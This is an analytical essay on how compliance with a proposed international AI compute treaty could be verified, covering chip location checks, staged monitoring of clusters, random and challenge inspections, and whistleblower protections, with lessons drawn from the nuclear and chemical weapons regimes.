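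In September 1993, almost two years after the first visits, the agency reported that the uranium-235 in the product and tails was consistent with the natural uranium fed into the plant. It had found no indication that the declared inventory was incomplete or that part of the weapons programme continued. The agency worded this carefully because no calculation could exclude a small missing amount.

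The agency had reached much the same conclusion about the inventory in its 1992 report, before South Africa admitted what the uranium had been for. A government can therefore give a complete inventory while concealing the purpose of the items on it.

South Africa was a favourable case because it had one main source of weapons material, good records and a government that wanted others to believe it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that elsewhere the older IAEA system, which concentrated on declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. China or the United States would have to account for far more owners, suppliers and chips than South Africa had uranium stores. Inspectors tracing chips would have one advantage, because most AI chips leave records with companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, whereas South Africa mined and enriched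 its own uranium. If the South African account took two years with full cooperation, inspectors seem unlikely to complete one for chips within the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for centralisation.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

Records show who bought a chip, but the buyer may have moved it since. A chip with a secret key inside could help to prove where it is now. A trusted server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number with its key and returns it, and the server measures how long this took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

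maximum distance = signal speed × time ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal travelling there and back. In optical fibre, signals travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply within 6 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Even at the full speed of light, the limit would be 900 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip can't be there.

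Slow networks and indirect cables make a chip seem farther away than it is, but a cheat can't use delays to make it seem closer. The method is good at proving that a chip is within a certain region, but it can't identify the building, because an extra kilometre of fibre adds only about a hundredth of a millisecond to the round trip and network delays vary by much more than that. To confirm that chips were near a declared site, inspectors would need a trusted server close to it, and they would also have to count the chips in person.

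Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it was developing optional software that data-centre owners could use to report the location of their chips. It planned to support Blackwell chips first, because they have stronger means of proving their identity than earlier generations, and was considering how to support the earlier ones too. At first, then, the software would not cover the previous generation, Hopper. Judging by Huang's figures, Nvidia had sold about 4 million Hopper chips outside China by October 2025. Smugglers could also choose not to install the software.

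The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would make such checks compulsory for exports. The version introduced in May 2025 would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require that advanced chips have a means of verifying their location before companies export them. Exporters would also have to report any chips they learned had been diverted. Because the bill is an export control measure, it would not help Beijing check on chips that stay in the United States. China is already suspicious of such features. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote-shutdown functions in a chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that the chip had them.

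A determined state could defeat the checks in several ways. Today's chips probably can't protect their secret keys from such a state, so it could copy a key into a small device near the trusted server. The device would respond on time while the chip worked somewhere else. The state could also run the hidden chips on an isolated network and never let them respond to the checks.

If inspectors had a full list of serial numbers from the factories, a chip's failure to respond to a query would still be informative. They could query every chip on the list, set aside those that responded from declared sites and concentrate on the rest. Some of the unresponsive chips would be broken, in storage or switched off for repair. If 1% of 7 million chips failed to respond, inspectors would have to find 70,000 chips and see them in person.

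## Inspections of smaller facilities as confidence-building

Some of the chips that have not been centralised will be in ordinary places, such as a university laboratory, a start-up's space in a shared data centre or a server room in a bank. Satellites and electricity records are unlikely to reveal a cluster of about 100 chips, so somebody has to ask the owner, and only a national government can ask every owner in its country. Scher and colleagues therefore leave the search for small clusters mainly to national authorities and have foreign inspectors observe it.

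### How a national search with foreign observers would work

The MIRI draft would have owners report their covered clusters to the government, and officials could compare these reports with sales records, including those for universities' purchases. It also suggests that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price so that nobody repairs them for secret use.

Governments already do similar work under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose inspectors come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* explains that companies, universities and individuals who work with certain toxic chemicals must give information to ministers and access to OPCW inspectors. The British authority, which deals with about 350 organisations a year, does the searching, and OPCW inspectors check the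 results.

Under Article V of the MIRI draft, foreign inspectors would accompany national officials on their visits and could see whether those officials check locked rooms. They would observe transfers by counting the chips that leave one building and arrive at another. They could also pick a few purchases from a distributor's ledger and ask to see the chips, or interview the technicians who installed the cooling. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, whistleblowers and custody records would probably remain useful even if a state split its AI development among fairly small clusters. The paper adds that suppliers of other specialised data-centre equipment may hold revealing documents.

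Small clusters are hard to inspect because they often share a room with other computers. Scher and Thiergart point out that a building's total power use reveals little about its AI chips if other machines there also use a lot of power. They also suggest keeping AI chips out of sensitive military sites, where an inspection could expose unrelated secrets.

Appendix D of the MIRI draft rates eleven tools by cluster size. In the table, the first symbol in each cell is the rating for national authorities and the second is for foreign verifiers. A filled circle means very useful, an open circle means somewhat useful but unreliable, and a dash means no rating.

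| Tool | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting | ● / ● | ● / ● | ● / ● | ● / ● |
| Supply-chain tracking | ● / ● | ● / ● | ○ / ● | ○ / ● |
| Inspections | ● / ● | ● / ● | ● / ● | ○ / ○ |
| Interviews and human intelligence | ● / ○ | ● / ○ | ● / ○ | ○ / ○ |
| Whistleblowers | ○ / ● | ○ / ● | ○ / ● | ○ / ● |
| Black-market monitoring | – / ● | ○ / ● | ● / ● | ● / ● |
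| Storage and compensation | – / ○ | ○ / ○ | ● / ○ | ● / ○ |
| Police stings | – / – | – / – | ● / – | ● / – |
| Satellites and aircraft | ● / ● | ○ / ○ | – / – | – / – |
| Power monitoring | ○ / ● | – / – | – / – | – / – |
| Firmware tracking | – / – | – / – | ○ / ○ | ○ / ○ |

The ratings for 100,000 H100-equivalents are the same as for 10,000, except that black-market monitoring is not rated at 100,000. At 100, satellites and power monitoring drop out. Five tools are still very useful to foreign verifiers, but mandatory reporting, inspections and much of the sales data depend on the host government. Only whistleblowers and black-market monitoring could work largely without its help.

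For small clusters, Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as more useful to foreign verifiers, who would see samples of the records, than to national officials, who would have complete records. This seems backwards, since they also write that the records would give foreign verifiers only "some assurance".

### What the term concedes

The If Anyone Builds It website calls this oversight a "confidence-building measure", which implies that finding no violations would not prove a state is complying. Scher and colleagues no longer use the term for the oversight, but in Appendix C they still use "confidence building" for the early exchanges of information that would come before any binding limits.

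The confidence that inspections of smaller facilities should build depends less on the number of visits than on whether a cheating government could have kept its hidden chips away from them. Suppose American analysts think there is a 20% chance that China is hiding a large stock of chips, and inspectors then accompany a hundred local searches and find everything in order. If a hidden stock would never have been near those searches, the result would have been the same whether or not China was cheating, so the estimate should stay at 20%. If the searches had a 50% chance of exposing a hidden stock, the clean result should lower the estimate to about 11%.

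Foreign observers can do more about honest mistakes than about deliberate concealment. If they trace 200 purchases from a distributor's ledger and find that 20 of the buyers should be on the register but are not, the national search has probably missed about a tenth of such buyers. A government that wants a complete register would welcome this finding. But a government that organises the concealment itself, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons, would also remove the hidden buyers' purchases from the ledger.

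*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that inspections should cover only the largest clusters and should protect trade secrets. It notes that American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. The concern about trade secrets is reasonable, since a start-up may keep everything valuable it owns on a few servers. But if inspectors never visited small sites, a cheating state would know to hide its chips there. A few unpredictable visits seem a fair compromise.

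Weak measures can also lead to stronger ones. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. International nuclear inspections began with research reactors and later covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and Washington and Moscow inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. This took decades, but the MIRI timetable allows two years at most.

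### The timetable

Appendix D deals with the largest clusters first because they could finish a forbidden training run soonest and are the easiest to find. The table's third column gives the time the smallest cluster in each group would need to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Deadline | Clusters under monitoring | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1.2 days | Teams go to major data centres to stop anyone removing chips |
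| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 11.7 days | Officials question server vendors and builders, and foreign verifiers investigate sites with unusual power use |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days | Clusters below 1,000 move to secure sites, and foreign inspectors accompany all major transfers |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years | Officials find the remaining small clusters while foreign verifiers look for secret state projects |

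The duty to report every covered cluster starts on the first day, and the government should share all the reports with foreign verifiers by day 100. The first two deadlines are feasible only because governments should already be tracking clusters above 1,000 before the agreement takes effect. Elsewhere in the draft, Scher and colleagues give a slower example, with ten days for clusters above 100,000 and another 30 for those above 10,000, so the exact dates are evidently open to negotiation.

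The deadlines seem to match the training times closely only for the smallest cluster in each group. A cluster of 9,000 H100-equivalents has a deadline of day 10, by which time it could have performed nearly eight times the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. A cluster of 900 could do the same by its deadline of day 100. Such runs would be illegal from the start, and they would still be far smaller than the largest runs of 2025. The gap is tolerable if training runs become dangerous near the size of those largest runs, but much less so if they become dangerous near the draft's limit.

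### How many chips the early stages would secure

Scher and colleagues argue that this order would secure most chips quickly, although most clusters would come later. They assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, the pattern often used to describe wealth, in which a few very large holdings make up much of the total. The number of clusters larger than a given size *x* is then roughly proportional to

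x^(−α)

If α is 1, there are ten times as many clusters above 100 chips as above 1,000. A lower α means the largest clusters hold a greater share of the chips.

The share secured early depends heavily on α. The next table gives the results for three illustrative values, assuming that clusters range from 16 to 1 million H100-equivalents.

| α | Chips covered by day 1 | By day 10 | By day 100 | Clusters left after day 100 |
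|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90% | 97% | 99.4% | 60% |
| 0.75 | 73% | 88% | 96% | 75% |
| 1 | 42% | 63% | 83% | 84% |

If all of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in covered clusters, an α of 0.5 would leave about 120,000 in some 3,000 small clusters after day 100. An α of 1 would leave 3.3 million in about 95,000 clusters. Inspectors could visit a useful share of 3,000 sites, but they could hardly do the same for 95,000.

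Scher and colleagues fitted their curve to a dataset of about 500 systems that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues compiled from public sources for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). The dataset is a weak guide to small clusters because it includes only systems that had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when they started up. In March 2025 the leading system was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so a new system needed about 2,000 H100-equivalents to qualify. The threshold was only around 35 in 2019, but systems from that time are little evidence of what start-ups and universities own now. The curve is therefore an extrapolation for recent clusters of between 16 and 2,000 H100-equivalents.

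Pilz and colleagues estimate that they captured 10–20% of the capacity within their definition, including 43% of Meta's, 10% of Amazon's cloud business's and none of Apple's. They also found only about 2% of the chips that Nvidia designed for sale in China. They warn that companies may announce their largest systems and not mention smaller ones, which would make the world's chips look more concentrated than they are. They describe the distribution of capacity only by country and by public or private ownership.

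The general claim is still plausible. In Epoch AI's newer list, 86 sites hold about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, and the list omits many other large sites. Monitoring would probably reach most chips within days. It is much harder to say how many would remain in small clusters, and a state that wanted to hide chips would need only a small part of them.

### Whether the stages give a state time to hide chips

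Scher and colleagues worry that a staged approach gives states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. The stages would probably make little difference to a government that planned to cheat from the outset, because it would have known about the agreement throughout the negotiations and could have moved its chips before the agreement took effect.

The danger is greater if a government decides to cheat later, or wants to add to an existing secret stock. It could take control of a hundred university clusters of 90 chips each before any foreigner had seen them, and tell inspectors that the universities had never owned that many chips. The 9,000 chips could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about 31 hours. The draft forbids such regrouping, but inspectors would have trouble proving it had happened without an earlier foreign count of the clusters.

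Governments could reduce this risk by requiring owners to report their chips' serial numbers within the first few days, even if nobody collected the chips for two years. Each government could also deposit a sealed copy of its sales records abroad on the first day. If it altered the records later, they would no longer match the copy, but the copy wouldn't reveal changes made before the deposit.

The MIRI draft compares its stages with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. The comparison is imperfect because underground tests remained legal, whereas a secret cluster of 50 chips would violate the draft and might go unnoticed for two years.

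### Random visits to listed sites

Once small clusters are on a register, foreign inspectors can visit a random selection. Suppose a state lists 1,000 sites and ten break the rules, for example by holding more chips than reported. If inspectors visit 50 different sites, each of the ten has a 95% chance of not being visited. The chance that inspectors miss all ten is about 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, so they have a 40% chance of catching at least one. With 200 visits, that chance rises to about 89%.

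Inspectors are much less likely to find cheating if the state concentrates it at one site. A single cheating site among 1,000 has a 5% chance of receiving one of 50 visits. If inspectors made a fresh selection every year, they would need about 14 years for an even chance of reaching it. All these figures also assume that inspectors recognise the cheating when they arrive.

Random visits are a good test of private owners and careless officials, who don't know which sites inspectors will choose. But a government that controls the list of sites can leave its secret site off, and inspectors will then never select it, however many visits they make.

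Inspectors could pick up some sites missing from the register by sampling from lists that the government did not compile. They might select buyers from the sales records of foreign server makers, or customers of a cooling-equipment supplier, and check whether each one appears on the register. This would still miss a secret cluster built entirely from domestic chips and parts.

### Evaluation visits under the Vienna Document

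The best-known confidence-building visits take place under the Vienna Document, which the states of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted in 1990. OSCE's *Key documents* lists its main measures as a yearly exchange of military information, advance notice and observation of major military activities, inspections, evaluation visits and contacts between armed forces. The German Federal Foreign Office says the yearly reports cover forces, main weapon systems, budgets and planned manoeuvres.

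An evaluation visit checks what a state has reported about one military unit. Under the 2011 version, a state must accept one visit a year for every 60 units it reports, up to 15 visits. If a state reported 1,000 units and gave false information about ten, 15 random visits would have about a 14% chance of reaching at least one of those ten.

In inspections under the Vienna Document, inspectors name an area and look there for military activity that the host should have announced, so they can find things the host has not listed. Inspectors of AI chips could choose an industrial district in the same way and ask to see every large server room in it. But the Vienna Document requires a state to accept only three such inspections a year, and at that rate inspectors would not reach most of a country's industrial districts each year.

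According to the encyclopaedia article *Vienna Document*, states carried out an average of 90 inspections and 45 evaluation visits a year between 1992 and 2012. These gave armed forces regular access to one another's bases. The system was much less useful when Russia massed troops around Ukraine. Ukraine requested details and, when Russia did not respond, called an emergency meeting on 15 February 2022. Russia invaded nine days later. Russia's silence was a warning, but satellite images had already shown the build-up, and the Vienna Document gave the other states no way to force an answer.

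States are meant to update the Vienna Document every five years, but the 2011 version is still the latest. The German Federal Foreign Office blames Russia for the lack of any update since 2016 and dates the last package of proposals to 2019. Still, the European Leadership Network (2025) urged the OSCE's leadership to prepare an agenda for new talks on confidence-building measures in 2025 and 2026. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto, 2025) argues for similar measures to make military uses of AI more predictable.

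### Random inspections of chemical plants

The OPCW's inspections of ordinary chemical plants are a closer model for visits to small AI clusters. These plants, which the Chemical Weapons Convention calls "other chemical production facilities", make chemicals that are not on the convention's control lists, but some of the plants could be adapted to make weapons. A state must declare a site that made more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals in the previous year. The threshold is 30 tonnes for an unlisted chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements found in many chemical weapons.

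The OPCW chooses which plants to inspect at random, giving weight to geographical spread and to what it knows about each plant. No state has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, and inspections of one category of plants making listed chemicals count towards that limit. If a country had 1,000 declared plants and ten were used for cheating, inspectors making 20 visits would have about an 18% chance of reaching at least one of the ten.

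Before the pandemic, the OPCW usually planned 241 industry inspections a year, most of them at these plants. For 2024 and 2025 it planned 200 a year, about 130 of them at these plants. States have declared roughly 4,000 such plants, so at that rate the average plant would be inspected about once in 30 years.

The visits have mostly found errors in paperwork, such as wrong figures or plants that nobody needed to declare. The OPCW has not announced finding weapons production on any visit. That record is weak evidence that no state is making weapons, because a government would have little reason to make nerve agents at a plant it had declared. The selection also excludes factories just under the 30-tonne threshold, which might be large enough to produce a dangerous amount.

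The OPCW's verification system was still working in 2026. OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) reviews states' declarations as of 31 March, and OPCW's *Annual UNSG Report on Measures to Prevent Terrorists from Acquiring Weapons* describes regular verification at industrial sites around the world. The system's most useful lesson for AI chips is that companies can tolerate occasional foreign visits. However, a limit of 20 visits a year would be far too low for a country with tens of thousands of small clusters.

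### The IAEA's small quantities protocols

Inspectors with limited time may want to apply lighter rules to small holders. The IAEA has done this since 1974 through its small quantities protocols, which simplify safeguards for states with little or no nuclear material. A state qualifies if its holdings stay within limits such as one kilogram of plutonium or ten tonnes of natural uranium. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024), the protocol suspends most of the detailed provisions in Part II of the state's safeguards agreement.

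The original protocol suspended the requirement that a state send the IAEA an initial list of its nuclear material, as well as inspectors' right to make routine visits. The IAEA could therefore hardly check whether a state had little enough nuclear material to qualify. Saudi Arabia kept the original protocol while it was building its first research reactor, and did not ask to end it until 2024.

The IAEA's board revised the standard text in 2005 to restore the initial list and the right to inspect, but each state had to agree to the change. For 2024, the IAEA could draw conclusions about only 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 still had the original text, and Grossi said this significantly affected the IAEA's ability to reach a credible conclusion. Japan's atomic energy agency (JAEA, 2026) notes that the yearly statement for 2024 was the first to withhold conclusions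 for that reason. In earlier years the IAEA had drawn conclusions about such states even though it had little means of checking them.

States are slowly replacing the older text. Timor-Leste's new safeguards agreement took effect with the revised version between July 2024 and June 2025, according to the IAEA. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* urges states that still use the older text to switch, or to give up the protocol if they no longer qualify for it.

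An agreement on chips could repeat the original mistake by letting owners decide whether they are small. Under the MIRI timetable, a company that reports 90 H100-equivalents could wait up to two years for monitoring, whereas one with 9,000 could wait only ten days. From the first day, inspectors would need the right to enter the building and count the chips, even if they rarely exercised that right.

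## Challenge inspections and the secrets they put at risk

Registers and random visits cover only places on a list. If American intelligence officers suspected an unlisted warehouse near Chengdu, the United States would need a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, to find out what was inside. Such a visit could expose a secret data centre, but it could also show foreign inspectors things unrelated to AI chips.

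### The procedure in the MIRI draft

Under Article X, a party with "credible information" about dangerous AI activities may request an inspection. The draft does not define "credible". The Executive Council can then ask for more information, propose an inspection or drop the matter. Every Council member must agree to an inspection. Once the Council calls for an inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours. Meanwhile, other parties may watch the site, and their officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.

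Both the requesting state and the host must approve the inspectors, and the technical body keeps lists of approved inspectors. The inspectors give the Council only information relevant to the agreement. No state has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the Council agrees to change the limit.

A worried state can also begin more gently, by asking for an explanation under Article XI. The suspected state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain itself. This could clear up a misunderstanding, but it would also give a government that was cheating five days' warning.

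Scher and colleagues say they modelled their procedure on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the two differ in several important ways.

| | MIRI draft | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What the council must do | Approve the inspection by consensus | Nothing, unless it wants to stop the inspection |
| Vote of the suspected state | A veto, if it sits on the Council | None |
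| Time limit for the council | None | 12 hours |
| Access to the site | Within 24 hours of the Council's call | Up to 108 hours after inspectors enter the country, plus at least 12 hours' notice |
| Searches at the exit | People and vehicles | Vehicles, but not people or their private cars |
| Choice of inspectors | Requesting state and host both approve | The director-general picks from a list of designated inspectors |
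| Yearly limit | 20 in each state | None |

### Who can stop an inspection

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, preparations for a challenge inspection start as soon as the request meets the formal requirements, and the Executive Council's deliberations may not delay them. The council can stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. It normally decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, according to the OPCW's *Executive Council*, but stopping a challenge inspection takes three quarters of all 41 members, or 31 votes. The requesting and suspected states cannot vote. If both sit on the council, it cannot stop the inspection when any nine of the other 39 members don't vote to do so.

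Under the MIRI draft, a single Council vote can stop an inspection. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself or an ally. The rule would work better for sites in third countries that both powers wanted to inspect. It fails when the two suspect each other, which Scher and colleagues consider the most acute case.

Taking away the suspected state's vote would not be enough, because the other member would then decide alone on its own request. Adding members would help only if the Council also gave up consensus. It would be simpler to let the United States and China each inspect a fixed number of suspected sites in the other country every year without a vote. The quota would itself limit harassment. The two nuclear START treaties gave each side a similar quota for declared bases.

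Governments may not want that repair. In 1984 Vice President George H. W. Bush presented an American draft of the chemical weapons treaty that allowed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union accepted mandatory challenge inspections in 1987. American officials then faced the prospect of Soviet inspectors at their own secret sites, and by 1991 they were arguing for weaker rules.

In 1998 Congress went further when it passed the law that implements the convention. The law lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if he decides it may threaten national security, although the convention contains no such exception. The US government also needs a criminal search warrant if the owner of a site refuses consent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulations, *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, still provided for challenge inspections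 in April 2026. But the United States has in effect kept a veto that the treaty doesn't allow, so the veto in the MIRI draft may simply be realistic.

A veto would still have consequences for the state that used it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that other states could presume that a refusal hides a violation, and that an agreement could make refusal itself a breach. The MIRI draft does not make a Council member's veto a breach, since the text gives members that right. But it lets any party with credible evidence of a violation take "Protective Actions", ranging from cyber sabotage to military strikes, which the Council reviews only afterwards. A blocked inspection could therefore leave the accuser to choose between doing nothing and using force.

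If intelligence had narrowed the search to 100 equally suspicious buildings, the limit of 20 visits would give inspectors a 20% chance of reaching the right one in the first year. Appendix D suggests sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters, which could use up the quota unless those visits counted as routine.

### Why nobody has used the chemical procedure

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge mechanism the most significant aspect of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention entered into force in 1997, but no state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, and no later request appears to have become public.

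A lack of suspicion cannot explain this. The United States has accused several members of violations without asking for an inspection, and Cuba has accused the United States of breaking the convention at Guantánamo Bay. *Countering Iran's Covert Chemical Weapons Program* (Stricker 2026) sets out American and Israeli claims that Iran has developed weapons from anaesthetics and other drugs. In July 2025 an Israeli diplomat told the OPCW's council that Israel had bombed a research complex in Iran the month before to disrupt this work. Israel could not have requested an inspection because it has never ratified the convention, but the United States could have.

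States have several reasons not to request a challenge inspection. The accuser must supply the information behind its concern, which may reveal how it obtained that information. Inspectors may also find nothing, since five days can pass between the notice and access to the buildings, and a suspect could use that time to hide the evidence. The council can then examine whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and should pay some of the costs. The suspect might also retaliate by demanding an inspection of one of the accuser's military laboratories.

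Governments may prefer other options, such as private talks, sanctions or force. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the United States and its allies should have requested an inspection in April 2018 instead of launching airstrikes.

Perhaps the possibility of an inspection has deterred some violations, though nobody can measure that. Some American officials and outside analysts warned years ago that the procedure would stop deterring violations if no state ever used it. After nearly three decades without a request, the first would look like an extraordinary accusation. An agreement on chips could avoid this by making challenge inspections routine from the start. For example, each side could carry out several in the first year, including some at places it does not seriously suspect. This would require removing the draft's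 requirement for credible information.

### What could leave a site within 24 hours

The 24-hour limit is much stricter than the chemical one, but chips are easy to move. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so ten thousand chips in their servers would weigh about 160 tonnes, which seven large lorries could carry. If two technicians need 15 minutes to disconnect a server and wheel it out, 20 pairs could empty the building in about 16 hours.

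The host would also have more than 24 hours' warning. A suspected state with a seat on the Council would learn of the accusation when the Council considered it. The draft sets no deadline for the Council's decision, so a cheating government could remove the chips before voting for the inspection.

The watch on the exits is meant to prevent this, but it can't begin until the Council has made its call and the watchers have reached the site. Officials flying from Washington to western China could take most of a day to arrive. Inspectors already stationed at declared sites could arrive much sooner, so the agreement should let them guard the exits of any suspected site nearby. The requesting state could also order satellite images of the building before telling anyone about its suspicion.

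The chemical weapons rules would give a suspect more opportunity to hide chips. Even for a declared facility, the host has up to 24 hours after the inspectors enter the country to bring them to the perimeter, according to the treaty text published by FAS. Inspectors may search departing lorries but not the people who leave. The MIRI draft allows both, which is sensible because a chip fits in a bag.

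A data centre would leave traces even after it was emptied. Inspectors could find transformers, heavy power cables, cooling pipes, fibre links and marks where racks had stood. Electricity bills and equipment orders might show when the load began and stopped. Inspectors could use this evidence to establish that the building had recently held several megawatts of computers, but not to identify the machines. The host could claim that it had mined cryptocurrency there or was still waiting for its first servers.

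Nuclear inspectors have better physical evidence than chip inspectors would, because chips shed nothing like uranium particles that would reveal what they had computed. In 2003 Iran delayed nuclear inspectors' sampling at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran for months and renovated the building in the meantime, but the inspectors still found particles of enriched uranium. Iran later admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

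Moving the chips would at least interrupt the project. The state would need a second site with spare power and cooling, and it would risk detection during the move. But 10,000 H100s can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, so the state could complete most of a forbidden training run of that size in the 24 hours before inspectors entered, then carry the model out on a single drive. A challenge inspection is more likely to stop a run that takes months.

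### How North Korea refused a special inspection

Nuclear inspectors from the IAEA have a similar power to carry out what are called special inspections. The agency's best-known attempt to use this power was in North Korea. The country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only in April 1992. The following month, North Korea declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment in 1990.

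Inspectors took samples at the reprocessing plant in Yongbyon. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium-241, so the amount of americium shows roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The composition of the plutonium also did not match the waste supposedly from the same work. North Korea therefore must have had more plutonium than it had declared, but inspectors could not tell from the samples whether the difference was a few grams or several kilograms.

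Inspecting two undeclared sites near the plant might have settled the question, because they seemed to hold nuclear waste. North Korea called them military sites with no connection to its nuclear programme. On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, formally requested access to both. Later that month the United States showed the agency's board satellite images that suggested an effort to disguise the sites. North Korea still refused access, and on 12 March it announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

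On 1 April the board found North Korea in breach and referred it to the UN Security Council by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against. Under the MIRI draft's consensus rule, China's vote alone would have prevented that finding. The Security Council called on North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it was due to take effect.

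Inspectors then lost evidence in May and June 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor without letting them set aside the ones they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. In October North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for two new reactors and supplies of fuel oil. The deal postponed the IAEA's full investigation until much of the construction was complete, but it collapsed in 2002, before construction had got that far. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Inspectors never examined the two sites as they had asked.

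The North Korean case partly supports inspections. Inspectors exposed a false declaration within months by analysing a few samples, and other governments learned from the refusal that something was seriously wrong. The 1994 agreement also stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years. But the right to inspect depended on other governments to enforce it, and they preferred a freeze to a confrontation over past production.

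A similar bargain over chips would be less useful. A freeze at Yongbyon kept North Korea from separating more plutonium, however much it had already hidden. But if a state promised to freeze its declared data centres and kept 10,000 chips hidden, it could go on using the hidden chips.

### Intelligence that states keep to themselves

Most challenge requests would start with intelligence gathered by individual governments, such as the American satellite images. Scher and colleagues expect each government to use its own satellites, intercepts and informants, and to pass what it chooses to a division of the technical body. They do not propose an international spy agency, and the draft does not oblige any government to share.

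Governments would share intelligence selectively. An agency might name a building without revealing that its source was an engineer inside, and other states would then have trouble judging whether the claim was credible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists this difficulty among the main disadvantages of national intelligence. If an accuser named the wrong building, inspectors would find nothing, and the cheating state would learn how little its accuser knew.

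Article X of the draft tells the technical body to protect confidential information, but a later paragraph requires it to give the United States and China everything it receives, without filtering. If American officials sent the body a report from an informant in a Chinese ministry, the body would apparently have to hand it to Beijing. The obvious fix is to let the body withhold information from the state it concerns. Without that exception, neither government would send the body anything it really wanted to protect.

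### Whistleblowers and closed states

A secret data centre needs engineers, electricians and guards, and any of them might talk. The draft protects anyone who reports a suspected violation in good faith, along with their family members and close associates. States may not dismiss, prosecute or threaten them, and confidentiality contracts cannot stop them from reporting. Other parties must offer them asylum, provide travel documents and help them leave safely. Scher and colleagues note that nuclear safeguards offer no such explicit protection. The precedents they cite for asylum include a 1949 American law that admitted up to 100 defectors a year with their immediate families, and a 1992 American law that gave up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

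The chance that someone reports the project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each of 200 insiders independently has a 1% probability of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is 87%, by the same formula as for sampling a register. At 0.1% each, it falls to 18%. A government can make each insider less likely to report by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely, and it can reduce the number of insiders by telling most workers that they are building an ordinary data centre.

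Scher and colleagues are hopeful that insiders would report cheating, because states would adopt such an agreement only if many people already feared advanced AI, and some insiders might then see reporting as a duty. But a secret project would screen out people who shared that fear first, and other insiders might believe their government's claim that the rival was cheating too.

The protections for whistleblowers are weakest where they matter most, in states that control the internet and their borders. Such a state can prevent a whistleblower from reaching either the reporting channel or an embassy, and it can punish relatives who stay behind. Mistreating a whistleblower would violate the agreement, but the Council would have to establish the violation by consensus, so a Council member could veto a finding against itself. The technical body must also share everything with Washington and Beijing,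 which conflicts with its duty to conceal whistleblowers' names.

Leaving the country does not guarantee an informant's safety either. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear centre, gave photographs and details of its weapons work to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. His evidence still changed what outsiders knew about the Israeli programme. An informant who brings photographs or serial numbers can justify a challenge inspection, but an anonymous message would probably not meet the draft's test of credible information.

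### What inspectors might learn

A host has good reasons to fear an inspection even if it has nothing to hide about AI. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are small enough to steal on a portable drive. Servers in a commercial data centre may hold customers' medical or financial records. The layout of a military building could itself be secret. Foreign inspectors might also leave a listening device behind.

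Arms-control negotiators developed managed access to deal with such fears. Under the verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. It must then make every reasonable effort to resolve the compliance concern by other means. The convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allows only inspectors the OPCW has specially designated to take part.

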